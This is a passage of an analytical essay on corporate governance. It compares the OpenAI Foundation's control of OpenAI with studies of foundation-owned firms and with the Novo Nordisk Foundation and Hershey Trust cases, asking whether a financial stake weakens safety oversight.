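If there were 20 reviews, a number invented for this example, the chance would be 28.5% for the first committee and 18.9% for the second. Someone who began by thinking OpenAI was equally likely to have either kind of committee should now think it 60% likely that money has no influence. That is a small change from 50%, even though one committee is twice as strict as the other.

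The count also leaves out delays that nobody proposed. A researcher who expects managers to object may never raise a concern with the committee, and a director who fears a fall in the share price may ask a gentler question instead of requesting a delay. But managers who expect a strict review may fix a model before submitting it, so even a very effective committee could have few formal delays.

The committee's private discussions would be more informative than its totals. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, and to release the board document that defines its powers. The dates would show whether Kolter's two delays came before or after the Foundation received its 26% stake.

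## What do studies of foundation-owned companies find?

The OpenAI Foundation has held its present stake for only about a year, but some European foundations have controlled companies for more than a century. A foundation, charitable or not, that holds a controlling stake in an operating company is called an enterprise foundation. Researchers have compared hundreds of foundation-controlled companies with ordinary ones. They have learned a fair amount about how profitable and long-lived these companies are, but much less about whether the foundations stop them from doing harm.

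### Two purposes in one charter

Enterprise foundations are especially common in Denmark, where they control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). They are also common in Sweden and Germany. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues) identified 372 German companies that foundations own at least in part. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Bosch all have foundation owners.

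Typically, a founder near the end of their career gives the company's shares to a new foundation. In Denmark the founder can't take them back. Hansmann and Thomsen think most founders want the company to outlive them, often with their name on it. Some also have no suitable heir, or want to prevent family quarrels, block a takeover or avoid tax. Until 1987, such a gift was not subject to Danish inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes.

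Most of these foundations have two purposes, preserving the company and giving money away, and the charter usually ranks them. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts continuing and developing the Hempel companies first. The foundation gives profits to charitable causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled." Danish law doesn't require it to give away any particular amount.

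OpenAI's arrangement reverses this order. The Foundation exists to pursue a mission that could, in principle, require it to damage the company. A director who sacrificed the company for the public good might be breaking a Danish foundation's charter but following the OpenAI Foundation's.

In other ways the two forms are similar. The directors of a Danish enterprise foundation usually choose their own successors, and no shareholder can remove them. They receive a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, and generally own no shares in the company. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people who oversee the managers don't gain financially from doing it well. Much of the research tests this prediction.

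### Patience

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that foundations are patient owners. It follows 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 others.

The foundation-owned companies borrowed less. Equity funded 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points, or 6 points against family-owned companies alone. Foundations also changed the size of their stakes less than other main owners did, and their companies' top managers left less often.

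Foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than the rest (0.48 versus 0.46) on a broader index of long-term behavior, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers investment, employment and financing. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored slightly lower on investment, and their long-term behavior was mostly in their finances.

Thomsen and colleagues estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. But founders often set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never became foundation-owned.

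For example, suppose 100 companies start in the same year, 60 fail within 30 years, and the founders of 10 of the 40 survivors then transfer ownership to foundations. All 10 foundation-owned companies reached age 30, compared with 30 of the other 90. Foundation ownership appears to triple the survival rate, even though foundations owned none of the companies during those 30 years.

Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that were already 30 years old. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others. This is better evidence, but some companies are over 30 when their founders transfer them to a foundation, and few founders would do so if the business was about to close. The study also counts companies that merged as having closed. Foundations rarely sell, so some of the difference reflects their reluctance to sell rather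 than their companies' health.

This research supports the earlier argument that an owner with a long horizon, such as the OpenAI Foundation, can tolerate a short safety delay. OpenAI would find it harder to copy the low borrowing of foundation-owned companies. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash. OpenAI depends on new investors, who may be less patient than the Foundation.

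### Profits in Denmark and Germany

Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others in most studies, and sometimes more so. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that they did slightly better among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. The newest international evidence, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), is more favorable. It covers 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned. For every $100 of assets, the foundation-owned companies earned about $2.40 to $2.80 more a year than similar companies, before interest, tax and depreciation.

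German results are weaker. Draheim and Franke (2017) compared foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found slightly worse financial performance. The foundation-owned companies used more labor but paid about the same wages. Block and colleagues studied the accounts of 136 companies from 2006 to 2016 and found that those owned by charitable foundations performed worse than those owned by foundations that support the founder's family. They suggest that charities often choose directors with little business experience, and that grant recipients have no vote to use if they are dissatisfied. In Schröder and Thomsen's international sample, however, companies owned by charitable foundations did at least as well as those owned by family foundations.

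Findings on stock market listings also conflict, which matters because OpenAI plans to list. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than unlisted ones and invested less. Block and colleagues found no significant difference, and in Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample the listed companies were more profitable.

All of these comparisons have a selection problem. Founders don't choose at random which companies to put in a foundation, and they are unlikely to choose failing ones. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that unusually high profits normally fade much sooner. This is a good answer if the original advantage was a popular product, but less convincing if the founder left behind a careful company culture, which could last for decades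 and might be why the founder wanted a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues accept that some of the causation may run this way.

The comparison group can also be misleading. Foreign buyers often take over very profitable Danish companies with ordinary owners, and those companies then leave the Danish stock exchange and the data. Foundations usually refuse such offers, so their best companies stay in the sample.

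Foundations of the kind being studied have helped fund much of this research. Thomsen's professorship at Copenhagen Business School is named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine enterprise foundations had helped fund the project behind their 2018 article, which had not mentioned this. The funding is a reason to give the less flattering German studies some extra weight. It doesn't make the funded papers' results wrong, and those papers openly report findings that weaken their own case.

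### The distance between the two boards

The finding most relevant to OpenAI comes from comparing enterprise foundations with one another. In some, the same people run the foundation and the company from the same office, while others have separate directors, staff and buildings. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) called this difference "managerial distance" in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* and measured it at 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008.

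Their index gives one point for each of six features. The table applies the same tests to OpenAI.

| Feature that earns a point | Does OpenAI have it? |
|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | No, nine do |
| Other investors own some of the company | Yes |
| The company's shares trade on a stock exchange | Not yet |
| The foundation owns more than one company | Apparently not |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | Unclear |
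| The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose, not one limited to a particular field | Debatable |

OpenAI would score between 1 and 3, a range that includes the Danish average of 2.1, but its boards overlap more than most. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) also sit on the company's board. In Denmark the average was 55%, although the boards overlapped completely at 39% of the companies.

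Each extra point on the index was associated with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given that the average return was only about 5%. The overlap between the boards seemed to matter most. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.6% on their assets, and those that shared more earned 3.8%. Companies with a small overlap did best, typically with one or two shared directors on a foundation board of six. Companies that shared no directors with their foundation did worse, perhaps because the foundation knew too little about the company.

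Companies with more distant foundations also changed their chief executives more often. Each point on the index raised the odds of a change in a given year by 91% in the 2013 paper and by about 60% in the 2018 version. At an index of zero, poor profits had no significant effect on whether the chief executive left. The data didn't distinguish firings from retirements, but one would expect this pattern if directors who also run the company find it hard to admit that its management is failing.

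Profitable companies can more easily afford separate offices and outside directors, so the causation could run the other way. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. It predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict a higher index later. They also argue that the structures arose largely by accident, from family circumstances and the founder's friendships, and that few directors had thought about how the structures might affect profits.

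The effect of distance became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when the 2018 paper compared each company only with itself over time. However, the boards hardly changed in five years, so there was little variation to test. The effect also disappeared among companies wholly owned by their foundations. OpenAI has outside investors, so it is in the group where distance seemed to matter.

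More seriously, Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, not safety. They offer two main explanations for the result, which have different implications for OpenAI. One is that separate directors are less likely to absorb the managers' views or go along with a group that has already made up its mind. That should help with any kind of oversight. For example, a director who didn't help plan a product launch will find it easier to delay it.

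The other explanation is that distance makes directors think like owners. In Denmark this meant carrying out the founder's wish for a successful company, and so paying closer attention to profit. At OpenAI, the effect of leaving the company's board would depend on how the Foundation's directors understood their job. They might become stricter about safety if they saw themselves as guardians of the mission, or keener on growth if they saw themselves as managers of a $300 billion endowment.

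### Do foundations prevent harm?

A patient owner gives up profit now to earn more later, while a restrained owner gives it up for good because earning it would hurt somebody else. Advocates of foundation ownership often treat patience and restraint as the same virtue. If OpenAI delays a model for six weeks, the Foundation needs only patience if customers wait, but it needs restraint if they move permanently to a rival.

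The broadest evidence of restraint comes from ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In a separate study using such ratings, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better than others on environmental and social measures. This suggests that they take their wider responsibilities more seriously, although Thomsen cautions in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that good results also require exceptional leadership and robust governance. An ESG rating combines many things, including policies and disclosures, so a company can earn a good one while selling a dangerous product. The selection problem applies here too, since a founder who cares about society may build a responsible company first and create the foundation afterward.

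Some foundation-owned companies also appear to protect their workers. Schröder and Thomsen found that such companies cut fewer jobs during the 2008 financial crisis, although the estimates were only weakly significant. Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned companies hired and fired at about the same rate as family firms. Even a clear result would have limited relevance to OpenAI, because employees are insiders whom directors know and depend on. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, so a board eager to please them might have found it harder to slow the company down.

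Schröder and Thomsen also found fewer signs that foundation-owned companies adjusted their accounts to make profits look better. This kind of restraint mainly protects investors. The companies were also more likely to publish a statement of purpose that went beyond profit, though publishing one takes little effort.

A theory about nonprofits gives a better reason to expect restraint. When customers can't judge a product's quality, a profit-seeking seller can cheat them. People running a nonprofit have less reason to cheat because they can't keep the profits, so customers may sensibly prefer to buy from one. This could apply to AI, since few customers can tell whether a model is safe. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership had a larger financial benefit in the life sciences, where quality is also hard to judge. Their result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that these companies'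 medicines were safer. The theory also applies less well to OpenAI, because most of the company's other shareholders can keep the profits, even though the Foundation's directors can't.

None of these studies tests whether a foundation made its company give up a profitable product that endangered the public. The closest evidence on dangerous risk-taking comes from foundation-owned banks in Denmark. From 1988, Danish law let savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did so, and only six of them survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that people partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring.

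Many banks with ordinary owners also failed in that crisis, and Hansmann and Thomsen don't give a survival rate for comparable banks. They suggest the foundations' origins were part of the problem. These banks had no admired founder whose wishes the directors could feel bound to carry out, and they were already mediocre businesses before the change.

The law had also required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Denmark dropped that requirement in 2011. It later adopted a rule discouraging majority overlap at enterprise foundations in general, and it asks foundations that have such overlap to explain why.

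## How did a falling share price change the Novo Nordisk Foundation's oversight?

Novo Nordisk is the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, an enterprise foundation, controls it but says it normally keeps the company at arm's length. In 2025, after the shares had lost about two-thirds of their value, the Foundation forced out most of the company's board and installed its own chair as the company's chair.

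### Shares, votes and grants

The Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that holds its shares. Novo Holdings has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes. It has so many votes because Novo Nordisk has two classes of stock. Each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*, and Novo Holdings owns every A share. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page puts the A shares at 24.07% of the capital in November 2024, which gives them

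(24.07 × 10) ÷ (24.07 × 10 + 75.93) = 76.0%

of the votes. Novo Holdings' B shares add the other 1.3%. Everyone else together owns 72% of the company, but they could all vote against the Foundation's candidates for the board and still lose. The Foundation has less power over the company's articles, because changing them takes two-thirds of the votes cast and also two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting.

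Novo Holdings also controls Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microorganisms for industry, with 25.5% of the shares and 63.4% of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* list four purposes. The first is to provide "a stable basis" for the business and research of Novo Nordisk, Novonesis and other companies in which Novo Holdings has a large stake. The other three are charitable: medical research, diabetes research hospitals in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Foundation's board must block any sale of the A shares. It may give up control only if the companies need that to stay competitive, for example in a merger, and only with the Danish foundation authority's consent.

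Novo Holdings collects dividends from the two companies, sometimes sells shares back to them, and earns returns on other investments. It pays the Foundation a dividend, which helps fund the grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* estimates that about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past ten years came from the two companies' dividends.

### From Wegovy to a new chair

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021, ahead of any other highly effective weight-loss drug, and became the most valuable company in Europe. But it couldn't make enough of the drug. Its US rival Eli Lilly caught up, and American pharmacies mixed and sold their own copies. The share price peaked in mid-2024 and then fell.

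On May 16, 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The company's board made this decision after talks with the Foundation, which supported it. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer. He said the Foundation wanted to be closer to the board's discussions because of "recent market challenges and the decline in the company's share price" (quoted in Nordic Life Science, *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*).

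Over the summer Sørensen pushed the board to name a successor faster. In July it chose Mike Doustdar, a longtime insider. The company issued a profit warning the same day, and its shares fell by as much as 30%. In September Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts, more than half of them in Denmark.

The disagreement became public on October 21, when the company called a special shareholder meeting and announced that its chair, Helge Lund, would leave along with the vice chair and five independent directors. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), the board had offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The board gave way because the Foundation had enough votes to insist on it.

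Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that the market was moving fast and that Doustdar needed directors with new skills and perspectives before the regular meeting in March. In comments reported by BioPharma Dive, Sørensen said the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market for obesity drugs, and he blamed this for Wegovy's lagging growth and the layoffs that followed.

Shareholders elected Sørensen and three other directors on November 14. *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025) reports that Lund told the meeting the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles". Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that, among minority investors, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, abstained and CalSTRS, the California teachers'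 pension fund, voted against the new directors.

Sørensen won re-election in March 2026, and three more directors joined him. At the start of 2026, the company expected sales and operating profit to fall by 4% to 12% that year. By November 4 it expected both to finish between 2% down and 2% up, and its shares rose 4.5% on the news, according to Dow Jones' *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Net profit for the first nine months rose 14%. The company also replaced its finance chief, who leaves at the end of December (Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026)).

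It is too early to credit the new board with this recovery. Much of it came from a pill version of Wegovy, which brought in 5.4 billion Danish kroner (about €0.7 billion) in the third quarter. Drugs take years to develop, so Lund's board must have overseen most of the work on the pill.

### The Foundation's wealth fell but its grants rose

Novo Holdings publishes the market value of the assets it manages for the Foundation. The 2023 figures come from its *NH fact sheet 2023* and the 2024 figures from its *Performance Report 2024*. The 2025 figures come from the Foundation's annual report, converted from kroner at the 2024 rate.

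| End of year | Novo Nordisk and Novonesis shares | Other investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €122 billion | €27 billion | €149 billion |
| 2024 | €111 billion | €31 billion | €142 billion |
| 2025 | €61 billion | €32 billion | €93 billion |

The shares lost 45% of their value in 2025, or DKK 375 billion, and the Foundation's total wealth fell by about a third. Its income and grants did not follow the same pattern.

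| DKK billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends to Novo Holdings from the two companies | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Novo Holdings' net profit | 53.1 | 17.0 |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the Foundation | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| The Foundation's profit | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| New grants, net | 8.1 | 10.8 |

The Foundation awarded 34% more in grants in the year its Novo Nordisk shares lost nearly half their value. It could do this because the company's net profit held steady, at DKK 102 billion in 2025 compared with DKK 101 billion in 2024, and the company raised its dividend slightly, from DKK 11.40 to DKK 11.70 a share. The shares fell because investors expected less growth in the future, which didn't reduce the current dividend.

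Novo Holdings also passes only part of what it receives to the Foundation. The two companies' dividends could have fallen by 60% and still covered the DKK 6 billion that Novo Holdings paid. The Foundation drew on its reserves as well, since its grants exceeded its profit by DKK 2.8 billion and its equity fell by the same amount.

The other investments are worth DKK 238 billion, or 20 years of grants at the level forecast for 2026, but they helped less than their size would suggest. Their returns fell from DKK 36.9 billion in 2024 to DKK 5.8 billion in 2025, which was the main reason Novo Holdings' profit dropped so far. Novo Holdings had also made DKK 10.1 billion in 2024 by selling Novo Nordisk shares, and it sold none in 2025. The charter also requires the board to set aside part of the reserve so that the Foundation can buy into future share issues and keep control.

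The Foundation's reported equity fell by just 7% when the share price crashed, because its own balance sheet records Novo Holdings at its original cost, DKK 2.1 billion.

A longer slump in the share price could still reduce grants. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had promised DKK 26.8 billion that it had not yet paid out, about three and a half years of payments at that year's pace, so cuts in new awards would take a while to affect laboratories. But for 2026 it forecast that new grants would rise again, to about DKK 11.9 billion.

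All this suggests that a fall in OpenAI's share price would have little effect on the OpenAI Foundation's grants in the short run. But the Danish foundation was better protected, because it had dividends from a very profitable company and a third of its wealth in other assets, and the OpenAI Foundation has neither.

### Was it the losses or the strategy?

The Foundation had enough money for grants, so a shortage can't be why it stepped in. It may still have cared about losing DKK 375 billion. In May, Sørensen named the share price as a reason, but this doesn't show whether the loss itself mattered, because an owner can also treat a falling price as a sign that the managers are doing badly.

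The timing suggests that the share price mattered. Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at the Novo Nordisk shareholder Union Investment, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen of Reuters that the company's "strategic missteps" included launching Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity. The company made that mistake in 2021, before Wegovy made it Europe's most valuable company, but the Foundation replaced the board only after the share price had collapsed.

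In fairness to the outgoing directors, a lack of manufacturing capacity is much easier to see after a competitor has taken customers. They noted that the company's market value had doubled since 2020, even after the fall, and that sales had risen by 129%, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026).

Most likely, the losses got the Foundation's attention and its view of Novo Nordisk's strategy determined its response. A foundation worried only about its wealth could have sold B shares, which its charter allows. Instead, it took a side in a dispute over how fast the company should adapt to the American market.

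It is hard to say how much the Foundation's financial stake influenced its actions, because the first purpose in its charter is the stability of the companies. It would have had a duty to act even if its stake had been worth very little. The OpenAI Foundation has no such duty, so if it removed OpenAI's directors because a rival was winning customers, its financial stake would be a more likely explanation.

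Lund's directors lost their seats after Sørensen complained that they had reacted too slowly while a competitor took the market, and a safety delay can look much the same from outside. The Novo Nordisk case shows that an owner with most of the votes can remove a board it considers too slow, and do so within a month of the dispute becoming public. It doesn't show that a foundation would punish caution, since nobody claimed that Lund's board was slow for safety reasons.

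### The critics and the Foundation's reply

The Foundation broke its own rules by making Sørensen chair of Novo Nordisk. Its *Novo Group Governance Principles* require the company's chair to have no ties to the Foundation. They also let a person sit on two boards in the group only if one is directly above the other, and Novo Holdings sits between the Foundation and the company. The Foundation's board approved the current text of the principles on November 6, 2025, eight days before the vote that made Sørensen chair.

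The same rules allow temporary exceptions if they are "strictly necessary", with a review every year. In the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, the board says the need for a leader with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs" the need for an arm's-length relationship. Sørensen is to stay for two to three years, help the new management restore growth, and find a successor.

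Many observers were uneasy. Evan Seigerman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, said the Foundation's votes gave it "carte blanche to do whatever they want". Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Rajesh Kumar of HSBC compared the Foundation to an activist investor, one that buys into a company to force changes on it. Manns was more forgiving and thought shareholders might tolerate weaker governance for a while.

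Worries about the board's independence had some basis. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* statement for 2025 lists only two of the five shareholder-elected directors as independent after the November vote. The company planned to have an independent majority again from March 2026.

The Foundation answers some of these points in its *FAQ*. Its chair answers to the rest of the board, which elects him every year and can choose somebody else. He leaves the room when the others discuss his position. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings to avoid leading all three levels of the group. The Danish Business Authority supervises enterprise foundations. Sørensen told investors that the Foundation did not want to be this involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

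These checks are real, but they are weak against a bad business decision by the Foundation's board. The regulator looks at whether a foundation follows the law and its charter. Sørensen chairs the committee that nominates the Foundation's directors, and outside shareholders, who own most of the company, have no say in the choice.

Hansmann and Thomsen found a link between a foundation's distance from its company and changes of chief executive, which gives another reason for concern. Novo Nordisk fits the pattern so far, since its foundation was still at arm's length when it backed Jørgensen's departure. Sørensen is now helping to carry out Doustdar's plan, so he may find it harder to admit if the plan fails.

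The Danish critics objected to an arrangement in which one person chairs both boards for up to three years. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board as part of the normal arrangement.

### Would it give up money for the public?

The 2025 dispute was about making the company grow again. In its public explanations, the Foundation discussed competition, skills and momentum, but not what patients pay, who can get the drugs or whether they are safe. It also fully backed the restructuring, which was painful for many people in Denmark. Foundation ownership did not prevent the workforce from shrinking from about 78,400 employees in August 2025 to 68,800 the following March (Novo Nordisk (2026)).

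*Engaged Ownership in the Novo Group*, an older statement of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims, commits the Foundation to encouraging its companies to create "environmental and societal value". This commitment is compatible with their giving up a lot of profit or none.

The foundation also funds better access to health care through its grants. In 2025, it promised the World Health Organization up to DKK 380 million over four years, partly to reduce unequal access to treatment for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. These grants are useful, but they cost Novo Nordisk nothing, which makes them a much easier choice than telling the company to charge less for its medicines.

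An earlier safety scare is not much of a test of the owner's restraint either. A case study by Copenhagen Business School (2023) records a media crisis and a drop in sales before US health authorities decided in 1971 that the enzymes in detergents were safe. An owner has no choice about losing money when frightened customers leave, whereas restraint would mean holding back a product that customers still wanted to buy.

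Suppose Novo Nordisk gave up DKK 10 billion of profit a year, about a tenth of the total, to sell its drugs more cheaply. The Foundation's 28% share of that loss would be DKK 2.8 billion, a quarter of the grants it awarded in 2025. Its directors would have to weigh cheaper medicine for patients against money for medical research, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors might weigh a delay for safety reasons against Alzheimer's grants. But the Danish directors could also refuse the price cut by citing their charter, which puts the company's stability first.

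## Why did the Hershey Trust try to sell its company, and why was it stopped?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation responded to a falling share price by taking closer control of its company. In 2002, the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust, usually called the Hershey Trust, instead tried to sell theirs. The trust is a Pennsylvania charity that controls the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and funds a boarding school for poor children. Its trustees thought it was risky to keep more than half of the school's money in one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general took them to court to protect local jobs, and they dropped the sale.

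### The school and its shares

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded the school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. The school later admitted girls and children whose living parents could not care for them adequately. It had about 1,300 students in 2002, according to Education Week (2002).

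Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the trust gets its power from shares with ten votes each. Hershey calls these Class B stock, and its common shares have one vote each. The trustee held almost all the Class B stock in March 2024, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*. The Hershey Company's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 54.6 million Class B shares and 146.3 million common shares in late July 2026, so Class B shares are 27% of the total but have 78.9% of the votes. The trustee's Hershey shares were worth about $11.8 billion at the end of March, based on Blarkad's *HERSHEY TRUST CO* (2026), a copy of a regulatory filing.

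The school's dependence on the company affected the business long before the trust tried to sell it. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes how managers grew cautious once they knew that orphans relied on their dividends. After World War II, Hershey's successor was so worried about swings in the price of cocoa that he rationed chocolate and built silos to store beans instead of building factories to meet booming demand.

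To explain this caution, Klick and Sitkoff imagine a company choosing between a project that will certainly earn $100 and one with a 60% chance of earning $200. The second would earn $120 on average, and investors who own many companies would prefer it. A charity that depends on one company might choose the certain $100.

The warrant has the opposite effect, making gambles more attractive. But the school needed a steady dividend every year, while the OpenAI Foundation receives no dividends and spends very little of its wealth, so it has less reason to fear a bad year. The caution at Hershey also concerned business risks, not dangers to the public.

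### Eight weeks in 2002

By 2002 the trust had $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey stock. The recent failures of Enron and WorldCom had reminded the trustees how quickly a large company can collapse. In meetings the previous December, the attorney general's office had also reportedly urged them to diversify.

The trustees could have reduced the risk without giving up control, for example by selling some shares back to the company. They rejected this and asked for bids for the whole company. Buyers usually pay extra for control, so a full sale would probably have raised more money.

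The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on July 25. Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, had tears in his eyes when he told employees about it, and said he disagreed with it. Residents held a rally and put up yard signs, one of which called the Hershey Trust "An Oxymoron". Attorney General Mike Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that year, and his Democratic opponent both publicly opposed the sale.

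On August 12, Fisher asked the local court that supervises trusts to require its approval for any sale. Later that month he asked it to block a deal in the meantime. At the hearing on September 3, a former Hershey chief executive, Richard Zimmerman, predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and might close the old main factory. The trust's investment adviser testified that its portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always earned enough to run the school.

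The next day, the judge issued an injunction barring the trustees from entering into any agreement or even an "understanding" that could commit them to sell.

Bids arrived anyway. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. On September 17 the trustees met for ten hours in a hotel. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. Just before midnight the trustees announced they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

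An appeals court upheld the injunction four to one the following day. By mid-November, ten trustees were leaving, including all seven who had wanted to continue the sale. Fisher had run television ads claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election by almost 10%.

### The law on selling control

On November 6, 2002, Pennsylvania made such sales much harder by requiring trustees, if the attorney general objected, to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the company or the charity needed the sale. The legislature softened the requirement in 2004 (Justia, *Prudent investor rule*, 2021), and the burden of proof is now on the attorney general.

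The law applies to charitable trusts that mainly serve people at a location in Pennsylvania and that received control of a listed company from their founder. The trustees must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before giving up control, and have the company tell its Pennsylvania employees at least 30 days before. The attorney general then has 30 days to go to court, and otherwise the sale can proceed.

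To win, the attorney general must show that the sale is unnecessary for the company's future economic viability, and that stopping it is necessary to prevent either a breach of the rules on prudent investment or harm to the charity's purpose. Under the investment rules, trustees must now consider the company's economic importance to the local community, so a court can take jobs into account.

The law leaves trustees much freer to sell shares they don't need for control. The Hershey Trust would keep a majority of the votes with about 9% of the company, if the Class B shares it sold became ordinary one-vote shares and the company's charter didn't set a higher minimum. The trust has used some of this freedom, reducing its stake from 32% in 2002 to roughly 27% now, while its share of the votes has risen slightly, from 77% to about 79%.

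### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the 2002 episode to measure how much the trust's control reduced the value of the company. Their method, called an event study, compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement one would expect from the market that day:

expected return = *λ* + *φ* × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here *φ* (phi) measures how strongly Hershey's shares usually followed the market, and *λ* (lambda) is their average daily return when the market didn't move. Klick and Sitkoff estimated both from the 100 trading days before the news.

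| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Newspaper reveals the sale plan | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Court blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | First trading after the trustees give up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The July jump was 21 times the normal daily variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because a study of one company can still mislead, Klick and Sitkoff checked their results against 600 randomly chosen days. The rise in July and the fall on September 18 remained highly significant, but the fall after the injunction did not meet the usual threshold for significance. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on July 25, perhaps because of unrelated news. Adjusting for that lowers Hershey's gain to 22.6%.

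The fall in September was smaller than the rise in July partly because investors had already begun to doubt that the sale would happen.

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion in total, including about $850 million for the trust, or 15% of its wealth. These dollar figures look too high, because they apply the 25.5% gain to the company's value after the jump. Applying it to the earlier value of about $8.5 billion gives a loss of about $2.2 billion for shareholders, including about $0.7 billion for the trust. Even at this lower estimate, the trust's loss comes to roughly $51,000 for each of the company's 13,700 workers.

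Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the trustees had been poor overseers, because they held three-quarters of the votes and could have made the company more valuable themselves but didn't. They also blame the attorney general for making the loss permanent. In their view, elected attorneys general usually ignore charities because supervising them wins few votes, and those who do step in may serve their own ambitions. Klick and Sitkoff tentatively support other kinds of supervision, such as letting donors sue or creating an independent agency, but warn that they can't tell from one trust how large the problem is elsewhere.

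The price jump is good evidence that the trust gave up money by keeping control, but weaker evidence of how well the trustees ran things. Even a well-managed company's shares often rise when it is for sale, because a buyer may want to combine it with another business or run something bigger. Klick and Sitkoff accept this possibility but argue that the trustees still missed a chance to collect the extra money for the school. That is a good answer about the trust's finances, but it doesn't establish that society lost $2.2 billion, since some of a buyer's savings might have come from lower wages.

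The same method could give a misleading result at OpenAI. If the Foundation announced that it would sell its power to appoint the company's directors, and the share price rose by 25%, investors might be expecting better management or fewer safety delays. An event study could therefore fail to distinguish a foundation that was wasting money from one that was doing its job well by holding back dangerous models.

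### Did the state have a good case?

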